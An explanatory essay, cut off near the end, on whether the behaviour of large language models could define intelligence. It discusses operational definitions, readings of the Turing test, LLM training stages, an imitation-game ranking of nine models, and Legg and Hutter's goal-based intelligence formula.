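# Large language models as an operational definition of intelligence

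## Background: operational definitions and how language models are trained

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually then train it further. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. These systems hold conversations, write programs and solve mathematical problems, but people disagree about whether they are intelligent, partly because they disagree about what the word means. Some propose to stop arguing about the word and define intelligence as what these models display. Critics object that nobody can see how the models do these things. A rival definition takes intelligence to be the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, it is an open question whether a system becomes more intelligent as it gets better at predicting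 text or at producing text that people rate highly.

### Operational definitions

Pointing to language models to define intelligence is an attempt at an operational definition, which defines a concept by the procedure used to test for or measure it. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who created pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what it meant to claim that a pressure had a particular value. He also learned from Einstein, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) recounts, that physicists had long talked of distant events happening at the same time without specifying any way to check. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), Bridgman drew the general conclusion that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations".

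Bridgman's main example was length. A person can measure a goal post with a ruler, but astronomers have to work out the distance to a star from light and a good deal of theory. Bridgman thought that, strictly, these are two concepts. Physicists may use one name for both as long as the two procedures give the same numbers wherever both apply, but he regarded that agreement as only a practical excuse for the shared name. He warned that a concept does not automatically extend beyond the range in which it was first defined. The warning applies to giving a machine a test designed for people.

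Psychologists had already met the problem. The American army gave intelligence tests to its recruits during the First World War, and a public quarrel over the results followed. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann complained that because the results are numbers, it is easy to mistake the test for something like a ruler. He argued that people have learned to isolate length and weight, in soldiers and bricks alike, but have not done the same for intelligence. The psychologist Edwin Boring instead defined intelligence by the tests, writing in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "Intelligence is what the tests test."

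People usually quote that sentence alone, which makes it sound more dogmatic than it was. Boring called it a narrow definition and a point of departure, to serve "until further scientific observation allows us to extend the definition". His way of extending it was to give many people an intelligence test and some other task, and see whether those who did well at one tended to do well at the other. He also distinguished what the tests measure from competence in general, and mentioned army surgeons who scored low on the tests but were good at their work.

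The standard objection to operational definitions is that they make it impossible to ask whether a test is good. Suppose a school defines intelligence as the score on its entrance exam. Then the exam cannot be a bad test of intelligence, and a pupil who raises their score by stealing the answer sheet has become more intelligent by definition. Anyone who finds this absurd must have some other idea of intelligence by which to judge the exam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Donald Gillies with stressing this point, and Bridgman himself admitted in 1938 that his equation of meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

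From the 1950s psychologists took a milder view, treating operational definitions as provisional tools and asking whether each test had construct validity, meaning roughly that its scores fit with everything else people mean by the concept. In a recent example, *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines artificial intelligence abstractly as the maximal capacity of an artificial system to achieve a novel goal through computational algorithms. Its operational definition replaces the novel goal with a novel standardized task that has objectively correct answers. A researcher needs both definitions to ask whether the task is a good stand-in for the goal.

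### Definition, criterion, measure, evidence

Someone who says that a test shows intelligence might be making any of four claims, which differ a lot in strength.

The most ambitious claim is that the test defines intelligence, so that being intelligent is the same thing as passing. A definition must hold in every possible case, including imaginary ones, so a single coherent counterexample, however far-fetched, would refute it. No possible bachelor is married, for example, and if someone could coherently describe one who was, the definition of "bachelor" would be wrong.

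A sufficient criterion for intelligence is weaker than a definition. Anything that meets it is intelligent, but something that fails it may be intelligent too. For example, breathing unaided is a sufficient criterion for being alive, but a patient on a ventilator is alive without meeting it. A still weaker criterion could hold in the actual world but fail in an imaginable world with different physics or unlimited computer memory.

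A measure gives a number, so we can compare amounts. A thermometer measures temperature by the height of its mercury, but the height is not the temperature itself. A measure is unreliable if it gives different results when repeated, and invalid if it measures the wrong thing, even if its results are stable. Boring reported that people could hardly change their scores when they retook a test, which is evidence that the test is reliable but does not show whether it is valid.

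Finally, a result may simply be evidence that the system is intelligent. It raises the probability by a lot or a little, and later results can lower it.

Evidence of intelligence, a measure of it, and a definition of it are easy to confuse. Watching an LLM solve a hard, unfamiliar problem gives an observer decent evidence of intelligence and perhaps the beginnings of a measure, but a definition requires a separate argument.

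### What Turing proposed

The best-known test for machines has suffered from this slide. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think but declined to define the terms, arguing that if ordinary usage fixed their meaning, an opinion poll could answer the question. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Turing's sample questions covered sonnets, arithmetic and chess. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. He also wanted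 to admit machines whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how they worked, a description that fits LLMs fairly well.

French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, called Turing's test "a simple operational definition of intelligence", and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges read it the same way. The reading is plausible because Turing dismissed the question of whether machines can think as "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and kept the test, roughly as Bridgman would have advised.

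The text is evidence against this reading, though. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's paper in a 2004 collection, pointed out that Turing claimed only to offer a "criterion", and that he considered a machine that does something that deserves to be called thinking, but so differently from a man that it loses the game. If such a machine is possible, winning is not necessary for thinking and so cannot define it. In a 1952 radio broadcast Turing said, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". He added that if he had to say something, it would be that thinking was a sort of buzzing inside his head, a remark Proudfoot quotes in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*.

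Copeland used the same distinction to answer a famous objection. A look-up table that stored a ready-made reply to every possible input would win the game without computing anything, and most people would deny that it thinks. This example refutes a definition, which has to hold in all possible worlds, but not a criterion for the actual world, where nobody could build the table or search it in time. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that even if look-up tables are physically impossible, some other way of merely simulating intelligence might not be.

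If the test is not a definition, success in the game may still be a sufficient condition for thinking, which is how the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats it. The philosopher James Moor took success to be inductive evidence, which an investigator would have to reassess on learning, say, that a hidden human had been operating the machine. On Moor's reading, many long games against skilled interrogators support a much stronger conclusion than one short game against a novice.

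Proudfoot rejects Moor's reading too. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and said that whether an observer regards something as intelligent depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the object. From this, Proudfoot concludes that, for Turing, the interrogator's reaction is part of what makes a machine intelligent. Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) takes a partly similar view, treating the test as a way to judge a system intelligent and giving less weight to what intelligence "really is". Kabbach's *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that the game targets the behaviour of average members of a particular human community. Treating success in the game as necessary for intelligence would be like treating fluent English as necessary for having a faculty of language.

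Reading the test as a sufficient criterion seems closest to the wording of the 1950 paper, while Proudfoot's argument relies heavily on the 1948 report. None of these readings has Turing defining intelligence as whatever the winning machine displays. He is therefore a weaker precedent for defining it by the behaviour of LLMs than those who cite him may think.

### How developers make a current model

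The conclusions that a model's behaviour supports depend partly on what its developers trained it to do. A current LLM usually goes through three kinds of training before someone deploys it inside other software.

Next-token training comes first. Developers gather an enormous body of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and cut it into tokens. The network takes in a stretch of this text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software then adjusts the network's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty it uses, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens, and the result is a base model. To write, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. Because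 a base model continues documents, it may follow a question with an answer, or with more questions if the text resembles an exam paper.

Preference tuning turns a pretrained LLM into an assistant. Developers typically begin with examples of good answers for the model to imitate. They then show human raters two answers to the same request and record which one each rater prefers. They use many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and adjust the LLM so that its answers score higher. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the LLM on the comparisons directly, and some use another AI system for part of the rating. In each case the training favours answers that people, or AI systems rating in their place, approve of.

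Outcome training is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results. The model makes many attempts at a mathematical problem with a known answer, or at a program that must pass automatic tests, and the training software makes the token sequences that led to success more probable. Models at this stage often write long working before they answer, and this working doesn't need a human rater's approval.

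The next step is to add a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model writes the next command based on that result. The model and harness together form an agent, a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly acting and observing the result. Adding a harness does not change the network, but developers also run outcome training with a harness in place, so in practice this step overlaps with the previous one.

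"It predicts pleasing text" is a fair summary of next-token training and preference tuning, but not of outcome training, which rewards the model when its program passes the tests, even if nobody has ever written such a program or would enjoy reading it. Models of 2026 have usually been through all of these stages. Part of the confusion arises because the network still assigns probabilities to the next token after all this training. So "it only predicts the next token" remains true of the form of the output, but it describes what training selected for only in the base model.

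Definitions in the literature can hide the difference between a language model and the product built around it. Rapaport adopts a definition of a language model as a system "trained only on the task of string prediction", notes that others distinguish the model from the product, and then for convenience calls both LLMs. An argument about pure string predictors does not automatically apply to an agent in a harness, and not everything such an agent does can be credited to next-token prediction.

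### When a proxy tracks a capacity

Prediction accuracy and raters' approval are proxies, quantities that people measure in place of the one they care about. A proxy tracks a capacity if systems that score higher on it have more of the capacity, and if this remains true after systems are trained to score well on it. These two conditions require different evidence.

Let P(s) be the proxy score of a system s, and C(s) how much of the capacity it has. The proxy tracks the capacity across existing systems if those with a higher P generally have a higher C. This is a correlation, which Boring already had the method to measure. Now suppose that training s raises its proxy score, and call the trained system s′. The tracking survives training if C(s′) is generally higher than C(s) too.

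Children who know more words may well tend to reason better, since wide reading could help with both, but drilling a child on the word list of one vocabulary test raises the score without improving the child's reasoning. Gignac and Szodorai therefore insist on novel tasks, ideally ones where the examinee does not know what type of question to expect. They argue that a high score after practice shows achievement or expertise. They judged the evidence for achievement and expertise in the AI systems of early 2024 to be stronger than the evidence for intelligence.

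The Loebner Prize, an annual competition modelled on Turing's game, shows what can happen when people design programs to score well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, observers widely conceded that entrants designed their programs only to beat the other entries, not to pass the full test. A program won every year, but in the transcripts from the 1990s, fairly unsubtle questioning exposed all the programs.

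Training on a proxy does not necessarily make it a worse measure. A weightlifter who trains only to lift more weight still gets stronger, because there are few ways to lift more without more strength. Whether a proxy stays accurate depends largely on whether the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the capacity it is meant to measure. Checking this requires some evidence of the capacity other than the score. Someone who defines intelligence as the score cannot make this check, because under that definition a higher score always means more intelligence, even if the test-taker stole the answers.

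## The proposal: let the behaviour of language models define intelligence

The case for defining intelligence by pointing at language models rests on a short argument:

1. People have argued about the meaning of "intelligence" for over a century without agreeing on a definition.
2. LLMs do things that people readily call intelligent, such as holding a conversation, writing a working program or proving a theorem.
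3. Researchers can run an LLM, copy it and give every copy the same test, which they cannot do with a person.
4. So researchers should let the behaviour of LLMs fix what the word means.

From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. People could use this definition without a theory of mass, as long as they had a balance and a good copy of the cylinder. Defining intelligence by the behaviour of an LLM might be attractive because it could similarly give people who disagree about the nature of intelligence a shared reference.

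### How researchers use the word

The first two steps of the argument are partly claims about how people use the word "intelligence", which a survey can test. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers, mostly academics, in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience. The answers date from November 2024 to January 2025, so the opinions about LLMs concern models that developers have since replaced, though the opinions about the word are probably less outdated.

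Respondents chose the criteria that mattered to their own notion of intelligence from a list with one-line explanations. The most popular was generalization, meaning success with new types of data and situations, which 86 per cent chose, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83 per cent each. Goal achievement got 55 per cent, though the survey explained it rather narrowly, as accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks. Choices hardly differed between fields, occupations or career stages. Researchers therefore seem to agree on much of what intelligence covers, even without a shared definition. They agree much less on how to measure it; 62 per cent thought no adequate test exists. A further 86 people started the survey but did not finish it. Many of them stopped after the questions about their background, which Højer and colleagues take as a sign that even interested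 researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence.

The survey gives less support to the claim that people readily call LLMs intelligent. Only about 29 per cent of respondents agreed that the LLM-based systems of the time were intelligent. Students were the most likely to agree, at about 56 per cent, while about 77 per cent of senior researchers disagreed. When respondents marked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, LLMs ranked between ants and amoebas.

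The percentages are rough because the sample is self-selected and mostly Western, and because the survey required a yes-or-no answer from people who may think of intelligence as a matter of degree. But if the behaviour of LLMs already fixed the meaning of "intelligence", most of these respondents would have been contradicting themselves, like someone who denies that the metal cylinder weighs a kilogram. Defining intelligence by LLMs would therefore change how researchers use the word. The change may still be worth making, but it can't be justified by claiming that everyone already uses the word this way.

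### Paradigm case, yardstick, definition

"Let LLMs fix the meaning" could mean at least three things.

The mildest version of the proposal is that LLMs are a paradigm case, a clear example from which people can learn the word. This allows other things to be intelligent too, just as teaching a child the word "bird" by pointing at a robin does not imply that only robins are birds. Examples also leave room for correction. People learned the word "gold" from samples long before anyone knew about atomic numbers, and a sample could later turn out to be pyrite. Likewise, someone could start with LLMs as an example of intelligence and later decide they were a bad one.

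A stronger claim is that researchers can rank other systems by intelligence by comparing them with LLMs. This requires a procedure for the comparison and a reason to think that systems that do better in it are more intelligent.

The strongest claim is that being intelligent means behaving as LLMs do. On this view, Einstein was intelligent because, and only to the extent that, his behaviour resembled an LLM's. This is the most literal reading of "intelligence is what these models display". The closest published work defends weaker claims, but the argument is worth examining whether or not anyone holds it.

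### Measuring LLMs against people

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues answer that it does. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science at the University of California San Diego.

They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They don't look for an exact threshold. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, they think people can recognize clear cases without one: humans have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator lacks it despite being superhuman at arithmetic. In a passage that a commenter quotes at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, they then compare real and imagined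 cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", to work out what the concept requires.

They conclude that general intelligence requires both breadth and depth, meaning abilities in many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and strong performance within them. According to Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the authors' university, they think a generally intelligent system need not be perfect, since no human is. They also think it need not master every task, work like a human brain, or exceed human ability.

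They sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest, which they call Turing-test level, requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever achieve. They credit the leading models of early 2026 with the first two levels, and point out that people call each other intelligent on much weaker evidence. People infer that a colleague understands something from what the colleague says and does, and the proposal applies the same rule to machines.

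The authors spend much of the comment answering objections, usually by describing something intelligent that lacks the supposed requirement. To the objection that LLMs have no bodies, they reply that people would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to them only by radio. They answer the worry about autonomy with the Oracle of Delphi, which spoke only when consulted. LLMs need far more data than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who reached it in one. LLMs also make things up, but so do people with false memories.

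Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, noticed that the authors shift their standard. They start with the tasks that humans can do, but when a critic points out that some of those tasks involve moving around, they call this an anthropocentric bias. If human abilities set the standard, movement seems to belong in it, and if they don't, the authors need to say what does. Will Conner, another commenter, thought the authors assume what they should prove when they appeal to the oracle. Someone who thinks general intelligence includes forming new goals in unfamiliar situations will say that an oracle which only answers questions lacks it, however good its answers are. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, objects that the authors slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with its own history. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a look-up table could also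 meet a purely behavioural standard.

Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that the two are not on a par, because people built the concept of intelligence from the human case. This does not refute Chen and colleagues' comment, since they also take humans as the paradigm, and a concept that starts from one example can extend to others. It is a stronger objection to defining intelligence by LLMs, which would make LLMs the paradigm instead of humans.

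The comment gives little support to defining intelligence by the behaviour of LLMs, even if every reply in it succeeds. It argues that LLMs meet a standard that people set using humans as the clear example, and LLMs could have failed to meet it. There would be no reason to cite olympiad medals as evidence if being intelligent simply meant behaving like an LLM.

### Taking a system to be intelligent

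Rapaport cares more about the judge than about the machine. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking competition, where the judges' preferences decide the winner and a judge who hates blue cheese will mark down an excellent blue-cheese dish. Cooking has no independent gold standard, and he thinks intelligence has none either, apart from a vague comparison with humans. He concludes that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholding judge". How the system produces its output doesn't affect the verdict, just as people call each other clever without examining their neurons.

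Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges from incredulous ones. A credulous judge is an ordinary person who talks with the system and does not tell it apart from a human, perhaps because they never tried. Anyone who accepts the AI-written summary at the top of a Google search has unknowingly become such a judge. An incredulous judge is an expert who probes the system for weaknesses and compares it with an ideally intelligent human. Rapaport thinks LLMs have clearly convinced the credulous public but generally not the incredulous experts.

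This might look like support for the proposal, since only behaviour and people's reactions to it count. But if the reaction decides, an LLM's behaviour does not fix the meaning of the word, because the same behaviour draws opposite reactions from different judges. Rapaport himself sides with the incredulous. He lists 18 features that they might look for, including acting without a prompt, revising beliefs and caring about truth, and concludes that current LLMs lack many of them. (He allows that models improve so quickly that parts of the list may be out of date, and several of the remarks he quotes in support are from 2023.)

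Rapaport's own example shows a problem with using people's reactions to decide whether a system is intelligent. Someone pretending to be Hamlet chatted with Eliza, a 1960s program that matched patterns and gave canned replies. Near the end, Eliza happened to repeat an earlier line in a new context, and the user remarked that he had never thought of that. Rapaport says we learn more about the user from this than about Eliza. If so, people can be wrong when they judge a system to be intelligent. Such reactions explain why people trust LLMs, which worries Rapaport, but they do not define intelligence.

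### A yardstick made of imitation games

Mitropolsky (2026), of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives the most exact version of the yardstick. His March blog post, *What is Intelligence?*, proposes that one agent is at least as intelligent as another if it can pass for the other when the other asks the questions. He calls this "perhaps the only definition of (relative) intelligence", which is the boldest claim in this literature. The definition is relative because it only ranks agents against each other. The agents can be of any kind, including people, and LLMs have no special place among them.

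Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, turned the idea into a formal test and ran it on nine LLMs. To compare agent A with agent B, they make B the judge and toss a fair coin. On heads, B converses with another copy of B. On tails, B converses with A, which has instructions to imitate B. At the end B answers whether its partner was a copy of itself. Let p(A, B) be the probability that B answers correctly. Then A ranks at least as high as B, written A ≥ B, if

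p(A, B) ≤ 1/2 + ε

where ε is a small allowance. A judge who guesses is right half the time, so the rule means that B does hardly better than guessing. A ranks strictly above B if A ≥ B holds and B ≥ A does not.

Since the coin is fair, p(A, B) is the average of two rates: how often B recognizes its own copies, and how often it catches A. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recognized itself in 39 of 40 games and caught Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22 of 40. The average of 0.975 and 0.55 is about 0.76, so Gemini ranks at least as high as Opus only if ε is at least about 0.26. With the roles reversed, Gemini recognized itself in 38 games and caught Opus in 23, and the average is again about 0.76. For any smaller ε, neither model ranks as high as the other, which contradicts the blog post's claim that any two agents are comparable.

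#### When the ranking is consistent

A yardstick should also be transitive: if A ≥ B and B ≥ C, then A ≥ C. This is not guaranteed here. If A could do everything B can, including imitate C, then A could imitate C. But B tests only some of its own abilities in A, and an imitation that passes B's test might not pass C's.

Mitropolsky and colleagues prove that transitivity holds if B sometimes plays a game within the game. While judging, B tells its partner to imitate C and then asks the questions that C would ask. A must then be nearly as good at imitating C as B is, or B would catch it. Suppose A ≥ B with allowance α, and B ≥ C with allowance β. Suppose also that

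- B starts the inner game with probability at least ζ, and otherwise does no worse than guessing;
- B, when it imitates C as a judge, behaves like the real C to within a statistical distance γ;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, A is no easier to catch when imitating C directly than when imitating B imitating C.

Then A ≥ C with allowance ε = α/ζ + β + γ + δ.

The division by ζ matters most. If α is 0.01, B starts the inner game one time in ten, and the other three terms are 0.02 each, the allowance is 0.16, which is tolerable. If B starts the inner game one time in a hundred, the allowance is 1.06. An allowance of 1/2 or more guarantees nothing, because no judge can be right more than 100 per cent of the time. The paper does not claim that current LLMs meet these conditions. In its data, with ε set to zero, just under 60 per cent of the chains satisfied transitivity.

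#### Passwords and bad judges

A can fail the test without lacking ability. Suppose every copy of B stores a password and B begins by asking for it. B will catch any A that does not know the password, however capable A is. The authors use this example to show why it helps to let A interview a copy of B before the game. A can then ask for the password and imitate B perfectly. In their experiments, Opus could easily detect Gemini before the interview but found it almost impossible afterwards. The interview did not always help, because some imitators picked up a few of the copy's habits and exaggerated them.

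An agent can also pass because the judge is bad. A judge who ignores the conversation and tosses a coin is right half the time. By the rule, every agent then ranks at least as high as this judge, even if the judge is a brilliant mathematician and the agent repeats one sentence forever. Something close to this happened in the experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 correctly rejected Gemini in 36 of 38 games, but it also wrongly rejected its own copies in 32 of 39. Its average accuracy was about 0.56, so with an allowance of 0.1, Gemini ranks at least as high as GPT-5.4.

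#### The results on nine models

The team ran 2,160 games without an interview and 945 with one. Because the pairwise results did not form a neat ranking, they gave each model scores that average over all its opponents. The fooling score is how often a model is mistaken for the model judging it, the distinguishing score is how often it judges correctly, and the Turing score is the average of the two. The table gives the scores for games without an interview, next to each model's rank among the nine on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a leaderboard built from conventional tests.

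| Model | Fooling | Distinguishing | Turing score | Index rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.810 | 0.769 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.721 | 0.772 | 0.747 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.907 | 0.550 | 0.729 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.735 | 0.680 | 0.708 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.745 | 0.568 | 0.656 | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.565 | 0.578 | 0.571 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.495 | 0.448 | 0.471 | 7 |
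| Qwen3 32B | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.454 | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.380 | 0.510 | 0.445 | 9 |

The two orders differ by only two swaps of neighbours. This is striking because the games have no fixed questions and nobody marks the answers. It is some evidence that imitation and detection draw on the same abilities as ordinary tests do.

The transcripts complicate this. The team sorted the judges' questions into substantive ones (about mathematics, logic, science, coding or facts) and ones about identity, style and manner. Among the games with questions of either kind, 88.5 per cent included at least one about identity or style, and only 7.2 per cent relied on substantive questions alone. In one game Gemini, imitating Claude, admitted to overdoing its Claude-like manner, and Opus decided that such a candid admission was typical of Claude.

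To see how much style mattered, the team repeated some of the games with instructions that forbade judges to use it and required at least one substantive question. Opus had caught Gemini in 22 of 40 games, but now caught it in 1 of 25. For Qwen3 32B, a much weaker model, the count fell from 24 of 25 to 7. When the team told Opus to ask the hardest questions it could check, it caught Gemini in 5 games and Qwen3 32B in 15. So Opus could often tell the models apart by ability when it tried to, but by default it had relied heavily on style. Opus still caught Ministral 8B, the smallest model, in 24 of 25 games without using style, and the results for most of the other retested pairs changed little.

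The Turing score is therefore a good proxy for ability across these nine existing models, but it is unknown whether it would remain one if models were trained for the game. Mitropolsky hopes that such training will produce ever sharper judges and ever more capable imitators. It might also produce models that are better at mimicking each other's mannerisms, since those decided many of the games. The 2026 paper is more careful than the blog post and says that agreement with leaderboards does not establish that the test measures a single quantity such as general intelligence.

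### If the models are the definition

The strongest version of the proposal needs only a sample of behaviour to point at, not a ranking, but choosing that sample is a problem. The kilogram worked as a standard because there was one official cylinder and it barely changed. Over a century, the masses of the cylinder and its copies diverged by roughly 50 millionths of a gram, which was enough to worry the people in charge of it.

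LLMs vary far more than this. A commenter at Leiter Reports asked what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent: GPT-4, GPT-5, or one particular conversation with either. Behaviour also depends on instructions. In a Turing test run by researchers in San Diego, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that the same network did much worse without those instructions. A base model and the assistant that developers make from it also behave very differently, as does an assistant with and without a harness. Defining intelligence by one model in one set-up is arbitrary, and the developer may withdraw that model next year. If the definition instead refers to whatever models are current, its meaning changes with every release, and an update could make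 a person less intelligent by definition even though the person hasn't changed.

Even after the model, instructions and harness are chosen, someone has to decide which of the model's outputs count. Rapaport once asked Google about the actor David Alan Grier, and the AI-written summary merged two men with the same name, describing an actor and comedian who was also an associate professor of science and technology policy. If intelligence is whatever LLMs display, then this mistake was a display of intelligence, which nobody wants to say. The definition could be limited to what LLMs display when they do well, but it would then depend entirely on what "doing well" means, and that cannot be "doing as LLMs do".

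Defining intelligence by LLMs also makes "LLMs are intelligent" true by definition, but this does not answer sceptics. Someone who doubts that an LLM can cope with unfamiliar problems can accept the new definition, use another word for what they meant, and still have the same doubt.

"The cylinder weighs a kilogram" was also true by definition, but nobody minded because people could already compare masses by putting two objects on a balance and seeing which side went down. The cylinder supplied only a unit. The dispute about intelligence is mostly about how to compare systems. When people disagree about which of two systems is more intelligent, choosing one of them as the unit does not help.

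For the same reason, the definition gives no way to identify a system more intelligent than an LLM. Suppose a new system solves problems that no LLM can solve. This makes its behaviour less like an LLM's, so by the definition it is, if anything, less intelligent. The imitation game does better because it at least offers a way to rank the two. A system ranks above an LLM if it can pass for the LLM and the LLM cannot pass for it. But suppose a copy of any LLM is given a secret password and demands it from everyone it judges. The copy can still pass for the original, but the original can no longer pass for the copy, so the copy ranks higher. Avoiding that result requires an explanation of why solving new problems makes a system more intelligent and knowing a password does not.

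## What a goal-based definition requires

A goal-based definition can explain why solving new problems makes a system more intelligent and knowing a password does not. Solving unfamiliar problems helps someone get what they want in many situations, while a password helps only where somebody asks for it. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the best-known definition of this kind in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006). They looked for what psychologists' definitions have in common and arrived at the sentence "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula, which they defended at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007).

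### The formula

In this framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible. But the reward can depend on winning a game, solving a puzzle or anything else, so the framework covers many goals in the ordinary sense. The agent's score is

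Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where

- π is the agent's policy, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action;
- μ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward;
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect to collect in that environment, which the framework caps at 1;
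- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity;
- Σ means that we add up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.

In a coin game from *Universal Intelligence*, for instance, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. Suppose a correct guess in round k earns 2^(−k), so the total can't exceed 1. If the coins are fair, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses one has an expected total of V = 1/2. If the coins always land heads, the same agent earns nothing, while an agent that keeps count of the heads soon switches to guessing two.

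The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and then 58. Under this weighting, agents that prefer simple explanations will score better on average. However, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the formula.

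Legg and Hutter use the weights to explain why they would not call Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, very intelligent. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward in one fairly complicated environment and little anywhere else. They compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward after which observations, usually repeats the best one, and acts randomly a tenth of the time. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it gets a higher score because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

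### A toy case

Suppose there are only three environments, with description lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A is perfect in the first and useless in the others, while agent B does fairly well in all three.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 2 | 3 | 5 | |
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.031 | |
| A's expected reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
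| B's expected reward | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.244 |

A wins narrowly because the first environment has more weight than the other two together, even though B seems to fit the words "a wide range of environments" much better. Deep Blue earns little credit because its speciality is complicated, but a specialist in something very simple can do well.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) makes a similar criticism of the full formula. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but according to the paper, performance in the simpler ones almost completely determines the score. This may be an overstatement, because there are so many complex environments that their combined weight could still be noticeable. But no single one can matter much, even if it is the one we live in, because its weight is less than 10^(−30).

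Swapping the lengths of the first and last environments, so that they are 5, 3 and 2, leaves B's score at 0.244 but lowers A's to 0.031, even though neither agent has changed. There may be no way to justify one set of lengths over the other, which is a serious problem for the formula.

### A language model as a policy

An LLM fits the formula quite easily. Its input is a history, in the form of text, and its output is a probability for each possible next token. If an action a is a message made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, including a final token that ends the message, then the probability of that action after history h is

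π(a | h) = p(t₁ | h) × p(t₂ | h, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | h, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

For example, if a reply has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and then gives the second 0.8, it will send that reply 40 per cent of the time. Changing the instructions, or adding a harness that summarizes old messages when the history gets too long, produces a different policy from the same network. This variation was a problem for defining intelligence by the behaviour of LLMs, but a goal-based definition gives each set-up its own score.

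However, the network alone has no score, because the formula needs several things the network does not contain. One is a reward, which someone has to supply because nothing in a stream of text determines which outcomes count as success. Legg and Hutter used a numerical signal because a dog or a cat would not understand a goal explained in words. LLMs understand instructions, so a tester can also state the goal in the first message.

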